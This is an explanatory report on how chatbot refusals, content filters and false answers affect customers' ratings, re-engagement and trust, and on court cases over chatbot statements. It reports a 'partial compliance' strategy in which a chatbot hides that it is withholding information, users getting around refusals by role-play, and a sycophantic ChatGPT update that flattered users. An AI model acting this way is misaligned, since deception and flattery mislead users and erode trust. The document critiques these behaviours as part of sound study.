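
During training, each reply gets a score for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s), both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

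r = h × s

Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Its reward is 0. A flat refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets a reward of 0.1, while a safe partial answer that scores 0.6 and 1 gets 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the rules allow. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a good alternative or a clear, well-argued refusal.

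To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a small model that differed only in this part of their training. Reviewers from outside OpenAI then compared the two versions' replies to a sample of real ChatGPT prompts about illegal behaviour. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%, and rated 90% of the new version's replies safe, compared with 87% of the old one's. When they compared GPT-5, which had the new training, with o3, they found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%.

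Automatic grading also showed large gains in helpfulness, especially for malicious prompts. Part of those gains comes from the scoring rule, which gives a flat refusal the lowest mark and any safety advice at least one mark more. The reviewers' judgement is better evidence, but they were assessing replies to other people's questions. They may find a partial answer more sensible than the person who needed the missing part would.

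The model can give a partial answer only if the question reaches it, so a company that wants this benefit needs a filter on incoming messages loose enough to let borderline questions through. The model's training and the filter on its answers then have to keep the reply within the rules. The pharmacy, for example, could let questions about overdoses reach the model and check its replies closely.

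### Is partial compliance honest?

The form of withholding that users liked best in the experiment was partial compliance, which Zheng and colleagues define as a reply that seems cooperative but is "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". The chatbot never says it is refusing, which creates what they call "an illusion of compliance".

A customer asks a pharmacy's chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. The company has forbidden advice on drug combinations, so the chatbot replies that many people use ibuprofen for pain and that its effects depend on several factors. Both statements are true, but the customer may well take them as permission, even though ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some blood pressure medicines. After a plain refusal, the customer would know that the question was still open and might ask a pharmacist. Askell and Carlsmith's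 rule that Claude should say what it cannot help with is meant to prevent such misunderstandings.

High ratings do not refute the objection, because participants could not rate omissions they did not know about. They rated partial compliance about as transparent as an explained refusal, with a slightly higher average, but a reply that successfully hides an omission will seem transparent. The experiment also ended with the ratings, so no participant acted on an incomplete answer and later discovered what was missing.

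Zheng and colleagues argue that the strategy both respects people's autonomy and keeps them safe. They also note that people soften refusals in similar ways to avoid straining a relationship. A shop assistant asked about a rival's prices may talk about her own shop's offers instead, and few customers would call that dishonest. An explicit refusal can also show someone with bad intentions which detail to ask for in another way.

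The comparison with good manners works only when little depends on the answer. A customer who gets an evasive reply about a rival's prices can tell that the question was not answered, and loses nothing. In the ibuprofen case, the customer cannot tell that information is missing and may be harmed. Respect for autonomy is a poor defence of that omission, because a customer who is unaware of it cannot decide whether to ask someone else. The assistant should tell customers that something is missing when knowing this would change what they do.

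A better reply to the objection is that a chatbot can give partial help and say openly that it is withholding the rest. In Yuan and colleagues' pyrotechnics example, GPT-5 first names the details it will not provide, then suggests the manufacturer's data sheet and offers to draft questions for the supplier. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method for steering a model's replies so that they likewise refuse explicitly, but add an explanation and constructive help. The pharmacy's assistant could reply that it cannot check combinations of medicines, that people on blood pressure tablets should speak to a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen, and that one is available now.

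Openness about what is withheld may lower satisfaction somewhat. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the open strategy most similar to partial compliance was redirection, which scored 1.3 points lower. But the two also differed in content, because redirection offered information about a related subject while partial compliance stayed with the question. Pasch's results on disclaimers suggest that people tolerate a stated reservation if real help follows. A company could test the effect of openness directly in its own chat by giving users the same partial answer on harmless subjects, with and without a sentence about what is missing.

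### From ratings to trust

A refusal can disappoint a customer without reducing their trust, and most of these studies did not measure trust. In Pasch's study, voters only chose the better of two replies. Zheng and colleagues asked ten questions about each reply, including whether people would use the chatbot again, but none about trust.

Nahar and colleagues came closest to measuring user trust. After the 18 answers, participants rated the whole system on qualities such as "trustworthy", "believable" and "reliable", on its friendliness and usefulness, and on whether they intended to use it again. Although participants gave individual refusals very low marks, the combined score for the system did not differ significantly between the five groups.

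This is encouraging for companies that need to refuse some requests, but it doesn't prove that refusals are harmless. With about 120 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small loss of trust. In every group, half of the definite answers were false, which may have lowered everyone's opinion so much that a few refusals hardly mattered. The score also combines trust with liking, so it might not show a change in one of them.

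Admitting that it did not know some answers did not make the system seem more reliable on other questions either. Participants rated the answers it did give as no more accurate or confident than those of the system that never refused. They had little reason to rate them higher, because the experimenters had spread the refusals evenly across the questions and the system still gave false answers to many of the rest. Users might come to see an assistant as more reliable over time if it refused mainly when it would have been wrong.

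None of these refusals implied that the user had asked for something improper. A refusal that does imply this could damage trust more, which would be consistent with the voting in Chatbot Arena, or less, if customers see it as a sign of care. Zheng and colleagues' results are evidence against the second possibility, at least for mild questions, because participants rated flat refusals as much less ethically appropriate than full answers.

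Customers also differ from the people in all these studies. Visitors to Chatbot Arena come to compare models, and often have no personal need for the answer. The models they judged are now old and gave more formulaic refusals. A bank's customer needs something done, so a false block may annoy them more. But they also expect a bank's assistant to handle a limited range of tasks, and may not mind when it declines to write a poem.

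To measure trust more directly, a company can show each blocked customer one of two fallback messages at random. Some days later, it can ask both groups whether they would rely on the assistant to change a delivery address or report a lost card, and whether they would rely on the company's staff.

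## Whether refused users leave

To learn whether refused users leave, researchers need records of what those users did next, because votes against refusals, like those Pasch analysed, do not show this. The best study of such records finds that refusals made users of several general-purpose chatbots less likely to write again, but it finds no clear effect for other such chatbots. There is much less evidence about companies' own assistants.

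### Why a raw comparison misleads

Comparing how many users write again after a refusal and after an answer does not by itself show whether refusals make users leave. Chatbots mostly refuse risky requests, and people who make such requests often leave soon whatever the reply. For example, someone who tries to get a rude joke out of a bank's chatbot may only want to see what happens.

Refused users can return less often than others even when refusals don't affect whether people return. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 provocative ones. Half of the people with ordinary requests write again and a fifth of those with provocative ones do, whether or not the chatbot refuses. If it refuses 50 ordinary requests and 450 provocative ones, 115 of the 500 refused users write again (23%), compared with 585 of the 1,500 others (39%). The gap of 16 percentage points arises because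 the chatbot refuses more of the provocative requests, and the people who make them are less likely to return anyway.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found the same bias in real conversations. Users of Koala-13b, an early open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal than after an answer. Adjusting for what people had asked reduced the difference to 3 points, which could be due to chance. The bias can also hide a drop in re-engagement. In one set of conversations with GPT-4o-mini, refused users were 2 points more likely to write again before the adjustment and about 5 points less likely after it, although that result could also be due to chance.

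### The same prompt, refused and answered

Kireyev's method relies on the fact that a language model picks each word partly by chance, so it can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. In the logs of GPT-4-Turbo, ten conversations open with the same request for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and answered once. Since the prompt was identical, chance largely decided who got the answer, much as in an experiment.

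The conversations come from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M records visits in 2023 to a demonstration site where people could try many models. WildChat records a free chatbot service that ran on OpenAI's models. Kireyev prepared each conversation in four steps:

1. A language model labelled the chatbot's first reply as a refusal or not.
2. A program turned the user's first message into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for messages with similar content.
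3. OpenAI's moderation filter supplied a risk score. Kireyev kept only messages that scored above 0.01, because refusals are concentrated among them.
4. Kireyev recorded whether the user sent another message.

The effect that Kireyev estimates applies to the conversations that the model actually refused:

effect = share of refused users who wrote again − share of them who would have written again after an answer

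An effect of −10 points means that, out of 100 refused users, ten fewer wrote again than would have if the model had answered. The share who wrote again comes directly from the logs, while matching and weighting are used to estimate the share who would have written again after an answer.

The matching method pairs a refused conversation with an answered one that began with a nearly identical message and had a similar risk score, then compares what the two users did. It is easy to understand, but it discards the many refusals that have no close match. For the open model Vicuna-13b, 537 refusals produced only 61 pairs.

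Weighting, which gives the main results, uses every conversation. Statistical models predict from each message how likely the user was to write again after an answer (m) and how likely the chatbot was to refuse (e). Let y be 1 if the user wrote again and 0 if not. The estimate is then

effect = [sum of (y − m) over refused conversations − sum of (y − m) × e ÷ (1 − e) over answered ones] ÷ number of refused conversations

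The first sum compares what refused users did with what they were predicted to do after an answer. The second corrects errors in that prediction, giving most weight to answered prompts that the chatbot could easily have refused. In the cartoon example, the refused user had a predicted 29% chance of writing again but left, which contributes −0.29. The user who got an answer had a predicted chance of 37% but also left. That prediction was probably too optimistic, so the correction adds back 0.37. The two predictions differ because Kireyev trained several models, each on a different part of the data. With enough data, the estimate is right if the predictions are accurate either for whether users write again or for whether the chatbot refuses.

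### How much re-engagement refusals cost

Kireyev applied the method to 15 models. Some appear in two samples, which makes 19 model-sample combinations, and 13 of these had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate. In seven of the 13, a refusal lowered re-engagement by 2.9 to 17.4 points. In the other six, the effect was not distinguishable from zero.

The table lists all 13. Its two columns of percentages are rounded and calculated from figures in Kireyev's analysis of labelling errors. "General" is a random sample of WildChat, and "risky" is a larger sample of only messages with a risk score above 0.01.

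| Model | Sample | Wrote again after a refusal | Expected after an answer | Effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | WildChat, risky | 17% | 34% | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 | WildChat, risky | 14% | 27% | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | 18% | 30% | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, January 2024 | WildChat, risky | 21% | 31% | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) |
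| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | 11% | 18% | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | 23% | 30% | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | 10% | 15% | −4.9 (−11.5 to +1.8) |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | 8% | 11% | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | 7% | 10% | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | 2% | 3% | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | 1% | 2% | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) |
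| Llama-13b | LMSYS | 7% | 7% | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | WildChat, risky | 33% | 25% | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) |

For the oldest version of GPT-4, a refusal roughly halved the share of users who wrote again, though the interval around this estimate is wide.

Refusals may have done harm even where the results are unclear. Only three of the six unclear results rule out a loss of more than about 2.5 points, and for GPT-4o-mini in the risky sample, the data are compatible with a loss of more than 11 points. Two of those three are uninformative because hardly anyone wrote to GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-4o-mini a second time even after an answer. The third is for Llama-13b, which was not trained as a chatbot. Kireyev considers this consistent with the idea that safety-trained models cause the losses, but one model is weak evidence for it.

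GPT-4o's refusals reduced re-engagement by 7.6 percentage points in general traffic and 2.9 in the risky sample, and Kireyev concludes that the size of the loss depends partly on who the users are. Part of the gap exists because users in the risky sample were less likely to write again in any case. As a share of expected re-engagement, the losses were about 42% and 29%. The intervals also overlap, so chance may explain some of the difference. Either way, a company can't tell from its choice of model alone how much refusals will reduce re-engagement.

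The wording of refusals may matter for whether users leave, as it does for ratings. With the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo, short refusals were followed by a drop of 16.6 points and long ones by a drop of 9.6 points. The intervals for these two figures also overlap, and the model may have given short refusals to different kinds of requests than long ones.

### What people write after a refusal

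Kireyev had a language model classify 3,046 messages that users sent after a refusal. In 58% of the non-empty messages, users repeated or reworded the refused request, and in another 20% they tried to get around the refusal, for example by asking the chatbot to play a character without rules. They moved to a new topic in about 10% and complained in 8%. When the chatbot had answered instead of refusing, users tried such tricks in 6.5% of their next messages and complained in 1%.

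In the table, only GPT-3.5-turbo's users seemed more likely to write again after a refusal. Of the messages they sent after a refusal, 41% were empty. An empty message makes the chatbot reply again, and in the conversations that Kireyev checked, the new reply often contained what the model had just refused to write. In 78% of the other messages, users repeated the request or tried to get around the refusal. Most of the apparent increase came from a few persistent users. When Kireyev matched only conversations from different users, it fell from 7.0 points to 1.9, which is indistinguishable from zero.

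A customer who sends another message after a refusal may only be retrying the request, so re-engagement is a poor sign of trust. A company that tracks it should count retries separately from messages in which the customer moves on to something else.

### How far the estimates carry

The method assumes that the embedding and the risk score capture everything that affects both the refusal and the user's next step. They may miss something, such as a style of writing typical of people who are testing the chatbot. Kireyev calculated that such a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal between matched prompts to overturn the result for four of the seven losses. A weaker factor could overturn the other three. When Kireyev repeated the analysis with a different program labelling the refusals, all the losses except the one for Vicuna-13b remained clear.

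A user who leaves a conversation has not necessarily left the service. In the three largest WildChat groups, about four-fifths of the matched pairs came from a single internet address, probably from one person. One of these people asked GPT-4-Turbo the same question in two conversations within a month. They gave up after it refused and carried on after it answered. If the refusal came first, the study counts a loss even though the person came back. Kireyev says the method measures drop-off within a conversation, not the loss of a customer.

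The conversations are in English, date from 2023 to mid-2025, and come from research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers. Kireyev warns against applying the numbers to consumer products. The effect could be larger or smaller among customers. A customer with a missing parcel has a strong reason to try again and can't get the answer from a rival's chatbot, but can telephone instead. People with general requests can take them to a different chatbot. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, modelled votes between pairs of chatbots and found that stricter commercial models let weaker open ones compete for risky requests.

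### A bank's chatbot that misunderstood its customers

The closest evidence from customer service is about misunderstandings rather than refusals. Li, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies*, examined three months of conversations from 2017 between 1,685 customers and a Taiwanese bank's chatbot, which handled general questions about credit cards, loans and exchange rates. When the chatbot recognised nothing in a message, it apologised and asked the customer to rephrase or to leave a message on the bank's website, a reply that to the customer is much like a filter's fallback message.

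About 9% of exchanges failed in some way. After a first failure, 14.9% of customers abandoned the chatbot, which Li, Yeh and colleagues defined as not returning for more than ten days. After a second failure in a row, 25.9% did. Kireyev cites the study's finding that a single failure preceded about 45% of abandonments. That is a share of the customers who left, not of all customers who had a failure, and it is high mainly because first failures are much more common than second or third ones.

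Even 14.9% probably overstates the damage. Customers used the chatbot only 1.7 times in three months on average, so a lot of them would have stayed away for ten days even after a successful conversation. The study has no comparison group to show how many. Customers could also turn to the bank's website, app or branches.

The study is more useful for spotting customers who are about to give up. Two reworded messages in a row were probably a strong sign that a customer would leave at the next failure. A company could offer to connect the customer to a member of staff at that point. Typed messages failed 25% of the time and button clicks 0.4%, so it may help to put buttons in the fallback message. The company writes the text behind each button, so it can check in advance that its filter will not block that text.

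### Experiments by companies

A company could find out whether refused users leave by giving similar customers different filter settings and comparing how many come back. Very few companies seem to have published such an experiment, and none of the published experiments appears to cover a customer chatbot.

The closest evidence on whether refused users leave is from Chai, which runs an app for chatting with fictional companions. In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) assigned separate groups of new users to five versions of the chatbot and counted how many returned after 30 days. Compared with a basic model, a version trained on users' own edits to its replies raised retention by 27.6%. The same version with a moderation layer raised it by 34.5%. A version trained only on edits that had passed a safety filter raised it by 20.6%.

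Lu, Korshuk and colleagues conclude that some moderation improves the experience and that a heavy-handed approach harms it. The comparison with and without the moderation layer only weakly supports the first claim. It implies that about 5% more users came back, but the paper gives neither margins of error nor group sizes. In a similar test on the same platform, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), the margins were about 4.5 points on each figure, so a difference of 6.9 points may be little more than noise. The second claim rests on versions with different training data, which could have affected retention for reasons other than moderation. Also, unlike a shop's customers, people come to a companion app for the conversation itself.

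Experiments on real customer assistants have tested the design of the whole system rather than the filter alone. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a new support agent handled 80.8% of conversations without staff, compared with 63.3% for the old one, while average satisfaction fell from 4.45 to 4.38. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports that the share of replies offering to connect the customer to a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, but actual hand-overs to staff barely changed (8.56% and 8.20%). A company could measure the same outcomes to test its filter, as long as it counts actual hand-overs and not just offers.

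### Measuring the effect on a company's own logs

Kireyev's method works for refusals by the model. A company needs its conversation logs, a program that labels refusals, an embedding and a risk score for each first message, and a record of what the customer did next. Labelling costs only about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, but collecting enough conversations is harder. Kireyev required at least 500 refusals for each estimate, so a company whose assistant refuses 2% of first messages would need 25,000 conversations. The assistant must also be somewhat unpredictable in what it refuses. Kireyev had to exclude Llama-2-13b-chat because it refused 68% of risky messages, which left too few comparable answers.

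A company whose model has not changed could improve on this by sending each message in a sample from its logs to a trial copy 20 times. It would then see which messages the model sometimes refuses, instead of predicting them. The comparison could focus on the customers who sent those messages.

This does not work for blocks by a content filter, because a filter normally gives the same text the same score every time. But the company can compare messages just above the threshold with messages just below it. If the threshold is 0.70, messages that score 0.69 and 0.71 are probably much alike, yet the filter blocks only the second group. The effect of a block is roughly

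(share who write again just above − share just below) ÷ (share blocked just above − share blocked just below)

Suppose 30% of customers whose messages score just above the filter's threshold write again, compared with 40% of those whose messages score just below it. If the filter blocks everything above the threshold and nothing below it, a block reduces the share who write again by 10 percentage points. If other rules exempt some messages, so that the filter blocks only 80% of those just above the threshold and still none below it, the reduction from a block is 10 ÷ 0.8, or 12.5 points.

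*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) uses 412 million Facebook comments to compare users just above the threshold for automatic deletion with similar users just below it. When Facebook deleted a comment by someone with no recent violations, that person posted about 4.6 fewer comments over the following week than users just below the threshold, who posted about 13. After four weeks, the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero, although the users whose comments were deleted still broke the rules less often. Facebook comments have an audience and customer chats do not, so the result may not apply to chatbots, but the same method can be used to study them.

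The company has to store the exact score of every message, including those that pass. Microsoft's filter reports only four levels of severity, which is too coarse. The result applies only to messages near the threshold, so it would not show what happens when the filter blocks a plainly innocent question. But a company considering a slightly looser or stricter setting only needs to know about messages near the threshold.

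A company should track more than a refused customer's next message, such as whether the customer finishes the task, phones the company within a day, complains, or uses the chatbot again within a month. These outcomes are harder to attribute to one refusal, because later replies also affect them, but they are better indicators of trust.

### What an A/B test can vary

An A/B test assigns customers to two versions at random, which avoids the problem of hidden factors. Kireyev argues that companies that rent a model cannot test its refusals this way because they don't control them. That is true of refusals the provider has trained into the model, but many companies can still vary their own filter settings and wording.

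The safest things to vary are those where the company would accept either version, such as the text of the fallback message, the point at which the assistant offers to connect the customer with a member of staff, and the threshold for swearing or for mentions of rival shops. For more sensitive categories, the company can first choose the strictest and loosest settings it would defend in public, then assign customers at random only within that range. It can test a new filter without any risk to customers by logging the new filter's verdicts while the old one still makes the decisions.

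A company should not switch off protection against serious harm as an experiment. To measure how refusing dangerous requests affects users, it would have to answer some of those requests. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues add that people with bad intentions could exploit a test that leaves some users without moderation. The pharmacy should not withhold the crisis line's number from a control group, or give half its customers unchecked advice on combining medicines. Testing stricter filters can also harm people, because blocking more questions about overdoses might keep a parent from getting an urgent answer.

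The company should keep each customer in the same group throughout. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026), the same staff also took hand-overs from both groups, and the researchers checked beforehand that the groups had similar escalation rates. The filter should score messages the same way in both groups, so that the company can compare only customers whose messages the two settings would treat differently. Including the many customers whom the change does not affect would hide its effect.

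Such tests need a lot of traffic. To reliably detect a fall in re-engagement from 30% to 27%, a company needs about 3,500 affected customers in each group. If the change affects 2% of conversations and each customer has one conversation, the test needs 350,000 conversations across both groups. The test in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* had about 35,000 in eight days. A small shop will learn more by having someone read its blocked conversations.

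A test can also favour the wrong version if the company measures only how much people use the chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT that users in an A/B test seemed to like. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered people and encouraged harmful impulses. People in the test had also been more likely to return every day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). A looser filter could also bring a company's customers back more often while giving some of them harmful answers. When the company approves a test, it should therefore decide who will read a sample of conversations from both groups and which kinds of harmful answer would end the test early.

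## What happens when a chatbot says what it should not

When a chatbot gives a false or dangerous answer, the customer may publish a screenshot or go to court. These cases show why chatbots go wrong but not how often, because they include only the failures that somebody thought worth reporting. In most of the cases below, a stricter harm filter would have made no difference.

### Poisonous recipes and an invented mother

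In 2023, the New Zealand supermarket Pak'nSave offered shoppers the Savey Meal-Bot, which used the technology behind ChatGPT to suggest recipes for leftovers. Some shoppers found inputs that made it give recipes for toxic gas and poisonous jelly, according to SBS's *Supermarket chatbot raises eyebrows after generating toxic gas, poisonous jelly recipes*. A spokesperson said they were disappointed that the tool had been used this way.

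The limits on the chatbot were too loose, mainly on what it accepted as food. A list of cleaning products is harmless as a message, and a recipe for a dangerous mixture can have the same cheerful tone as any other recipe. A harm filter catches the recipe only if it can detect that the ingredients are dangerous together. A supermarket already has a list of the foods it sells, so it could restrict the chatbot to those ingredients.

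The Australian supermarket Woolworths had a milder problem with its assistant, Olive, in February 2026. RNZ (2026) collected complaints that Olive talked about its relatives and made fake typing sounds while it looked something up. One user reported that it had claimed to be a real person and shared memories of its mother's angry voice. Woolworths said that an employee had, years earlier, written several replies about birthdays to make Olive more personal. The company removed them after the complaints.

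Woolworths had recently upgraded Olive with Google's technology (Inside Retail, 2026). An upgrade may bring old text into conversations where nobody expects it. A filter for hate or violence would not block a story about somebody's mother, but a guard model with the rule "The assistant must not claim to be human" could have caught the worst replies.

Olive also gave wrong prices, which the University of Sydney (2026) treats as a separate fault. A language model generates answers from patterns it has learned, so it can reliably give today's prices only if the company connects it to a live database and the connection works.

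### Polite and wrong

Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer a false answer that contained no offensive language. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes the case. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled this out.

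Moffatt bought two flights for about C$1,640 and applied for a partial refund, which Air Canada refused. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada also offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

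The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada does not establish that a language model invented a rule, though people often cite the case as an example of that. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee may well have written the chatbot's false statement in advance.

The cost was small because only one passenger sued. A false answer to a common question can reach everyone who asks it. If 1,000 passengers had relied on the same answer and lost the same amount, the damages would have come to about C$650,000.

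A more recent case did involve an AI chatbot, run by Aesthetify, a German company that offers cosmetic treatments by two doctors who call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When asked in April 2025 whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot said yes and offered to book an appointment. In two further answers, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist in Germany. Neither doctor had completed specialist training.

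The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent Aesthetify a warning letter. The company switched the chatbot off at once, then added an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the word "Facharzt" (specialist doctor) and a keyword filter that removed the word from the chatbot's answers. Aesthetify admitted the mistake but would not sign a binding promise or pay the association's €260 in costs. In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm ordered the company to pay the €260 with interest and the costs of the case. Each further violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000.

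The keyword filter stopped the false claims, but it can also block true ones. Aesthetify had advertised that some of its current or former doctors really were specialists. A chatbot that can never use the word cannot tell a patient this. An approved list of each doctor's qualifications would let the chatbot give the true answer while still blocking false claims.

### Advice that belonged to an electrician

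A chatbot can also give an answer that may be technically correct but illegal for the customer to follow. A customer in Queensland asked the assistant of Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, how to replace the plug on an extension cord. The assistant gave six steps, Internet Retailing reports, although only a licensed electrician may do this work there.

Bunnings introduced the assistant to help people find products, get advice on do-it-yourself jobs and learn about the brand. This purpose was too broad, because "do-it-yourself" can include jobs that customers are not allowed to do themselves. Bunnings responded by strengthening its safeguards so that the assistant would refer anyone asking for advice on electrical, plumbing or other licensed work to a qualified tradesperson.

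That rule is easy to enforce, but if the company applies it broadly, it will also cover harmless questions, such as which extension cord suits a lawnmower. Under a narrower rule, the assistant could help customers choose a product and refer them to a tradesperson only for repairs and installation.

### What a stricter filter would have changed

The table compares the effect of a stricter harm filter with a remedy aimed at the cause:

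| Failure | Would a stricter harm filter have helped? | A more direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Pak'nSave's poisonous recipes | Perhaps, if it recognised the dangerous mixture | A list of permitted ingredients |
| Olive's stories about its mother | No | A review of old scripts and a rule against claiming to be human |
| Olive's wrong prices | No | A working connection to current prices |
| Air Canada's refund rule | No | A comparison with the airline's own bereavement page |
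| Aesthetify's specialist titles | No | A check for claims that no company document supports |
| Bunnings' repair instructions | Probably not | A rule for work that requires a licence |

Microsoft's filter would have allowed the Air Canada chatbot's answer even at its strictest setting, because the answer contained no hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm. A strict filter would have been more likely to block Moffatt's question than the answer, because the question mentioned a death.

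Air Canada and Aesthetify also needed different checks for false answers. Air Canada's bereavement page contradicted its chatbot, so comparing the two could have exposed the error. Aesthetify said its chatbot worked only from the company's web pages and lists of common questions, which never described the two doctors as specialists. Aesthetify needed a check that flagged any claim about a doctor's qualifications that the documents did not support, because a check only for contradictions might have found none.

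### Whether the company is responsible for the chatbot's words

In Moffatt's case, the Civil Resolution Tribunal applied the ordinary Canadian law on negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this led to a loss.

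Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another.

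The Air Canada decision is a weak precedent. The tribunal handles claims of up to C$5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, and Air Canada offered little evidence. The airline relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether clear terms could protect a company. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) still expect the reasoning to appeal to South African courts, though the decision does not bind them.

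The Hamm court reached a similar result on different grounds. It treated the chatbot's answers as Aesthetify's own commercial conduct under unfair competition law. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could have foreseen its mistakes. The court answered that the company had put the chatbot on its website and could limit what it said. As proof, it cited the instruction and keyword filter that Aesthetify had added after the warning. The court also held the company responsible for the contractor who had built the chatbot.

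Aesthetify would have lost even under a rule that required only reasonable precautions. The court considered it obvious that patients would ask about a cosmetic doctor's qualifications, and a false answer was easy to prevent. The court did not decide whether a company is also liable when a customer provokes a false answer with a leading question. This open question matters for cases like Pak'nSave's, where people deliberately tried to get strange results.

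The court also rejected the argument that customers know chatbots make mistakes and check their answers. It reasoned that many people trust a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people do, but it cited no study to support this. The ruling was not final in June 2026, and the court has allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

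DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that both cases may be signs that courts will effectively hold companies strictly liable for their chatbots, however careful the companies were. Strict liability describes the German ruling better than the Canadian one. Evidence of thorough checking could help a company defend itself under Moffatt's legal test, but it would make no difference under the Hamm court's main line of reasoning.

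### When the chatbot talks about somebody else

A false answer can also harm a person or business that never used the chatbot. In LG München I (2026), the Munich Regional Court considered Google's AI Overviews, summaries that Google's model writes in response to a search. For a search combining the name of a German publishing house with the word for "scam", which Google's own search box had suggested, the overview began with "Yes". It described the publisher's practices as dubious and connected it with other companies, although none of the linked pages mentioned such a connection.

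On 28 May 2026, the Munich court issued an interim injunction that barred Google from repeating most of the claims about the publisher and a related company. German courts normally hold a search engine responsible for a linked page only after somebody has reported an obvious violation, because the search engine cannot check the whole internet. The court found that this protection did not apply because the overview was Google's own statement, with its own wording and structure and claims found in none of the sources. Google could also have checked the text against those sources.

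Google argued that users could follow the links and check the claims themselves. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse the person who made it. It also said that there would be a gap in the law if Google were not responsible, because the publisher could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the false claims.

The ruling comes from a lower court and is provisional. Google argued that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), and told Xpert.Digital (2026) that it planned to appeal. The court did not decide whether Google had to check an overview before anyone complained, because the publisher had already complained. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, considers the court's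 theory of liability unusual but the falsehood ordinary.

The Munich ruling matters most for customer chatbots when they discuss other businesses. If a pharmacy's chatbot falsely said that a rival sold expired medicines, the rival might rely on the same reasoning. Part of that reasoning fits a pharmacy less well, because the Munich court stressed that Google controlled its own algorithms, whereas a pharmacy usually rents its model. The Hamm court, however, was satisfied with much less control.

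Statutes in some other countries lead to similar results. According to DLA Piper, no American court appears to have decided a similar case by June 2026. A California law, AB 316, bars companies from arguing in civil cases that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or partly someone else's fault.

In Australia, a chatbot that falsely promises a refund may be engaging in misleading conduct under consumer law, but so may one that tells shoppers they have no right to a remedy when they do, according to Inside Retail. A retailer that sets its chatbot to refuse every refund request would therefore replace one legal risk with another. The chatbot could instead pass disputed refunds to staff.

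### How people react once they discover a false answer

A customer who never discovers that an answer was false has no reason to lose trust. Researchers therefore need to measure trust after people learn the truth, and preferably before as well. *When Should I Trust This* (2026) uses this design to compare ways of showing how reliable a chatbot's answers are. Participants saw a screenshot of a question and an answer, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they would trust the chatbot's responses. The researchers then revealed the correct answer and asked participants to rate their trust again.

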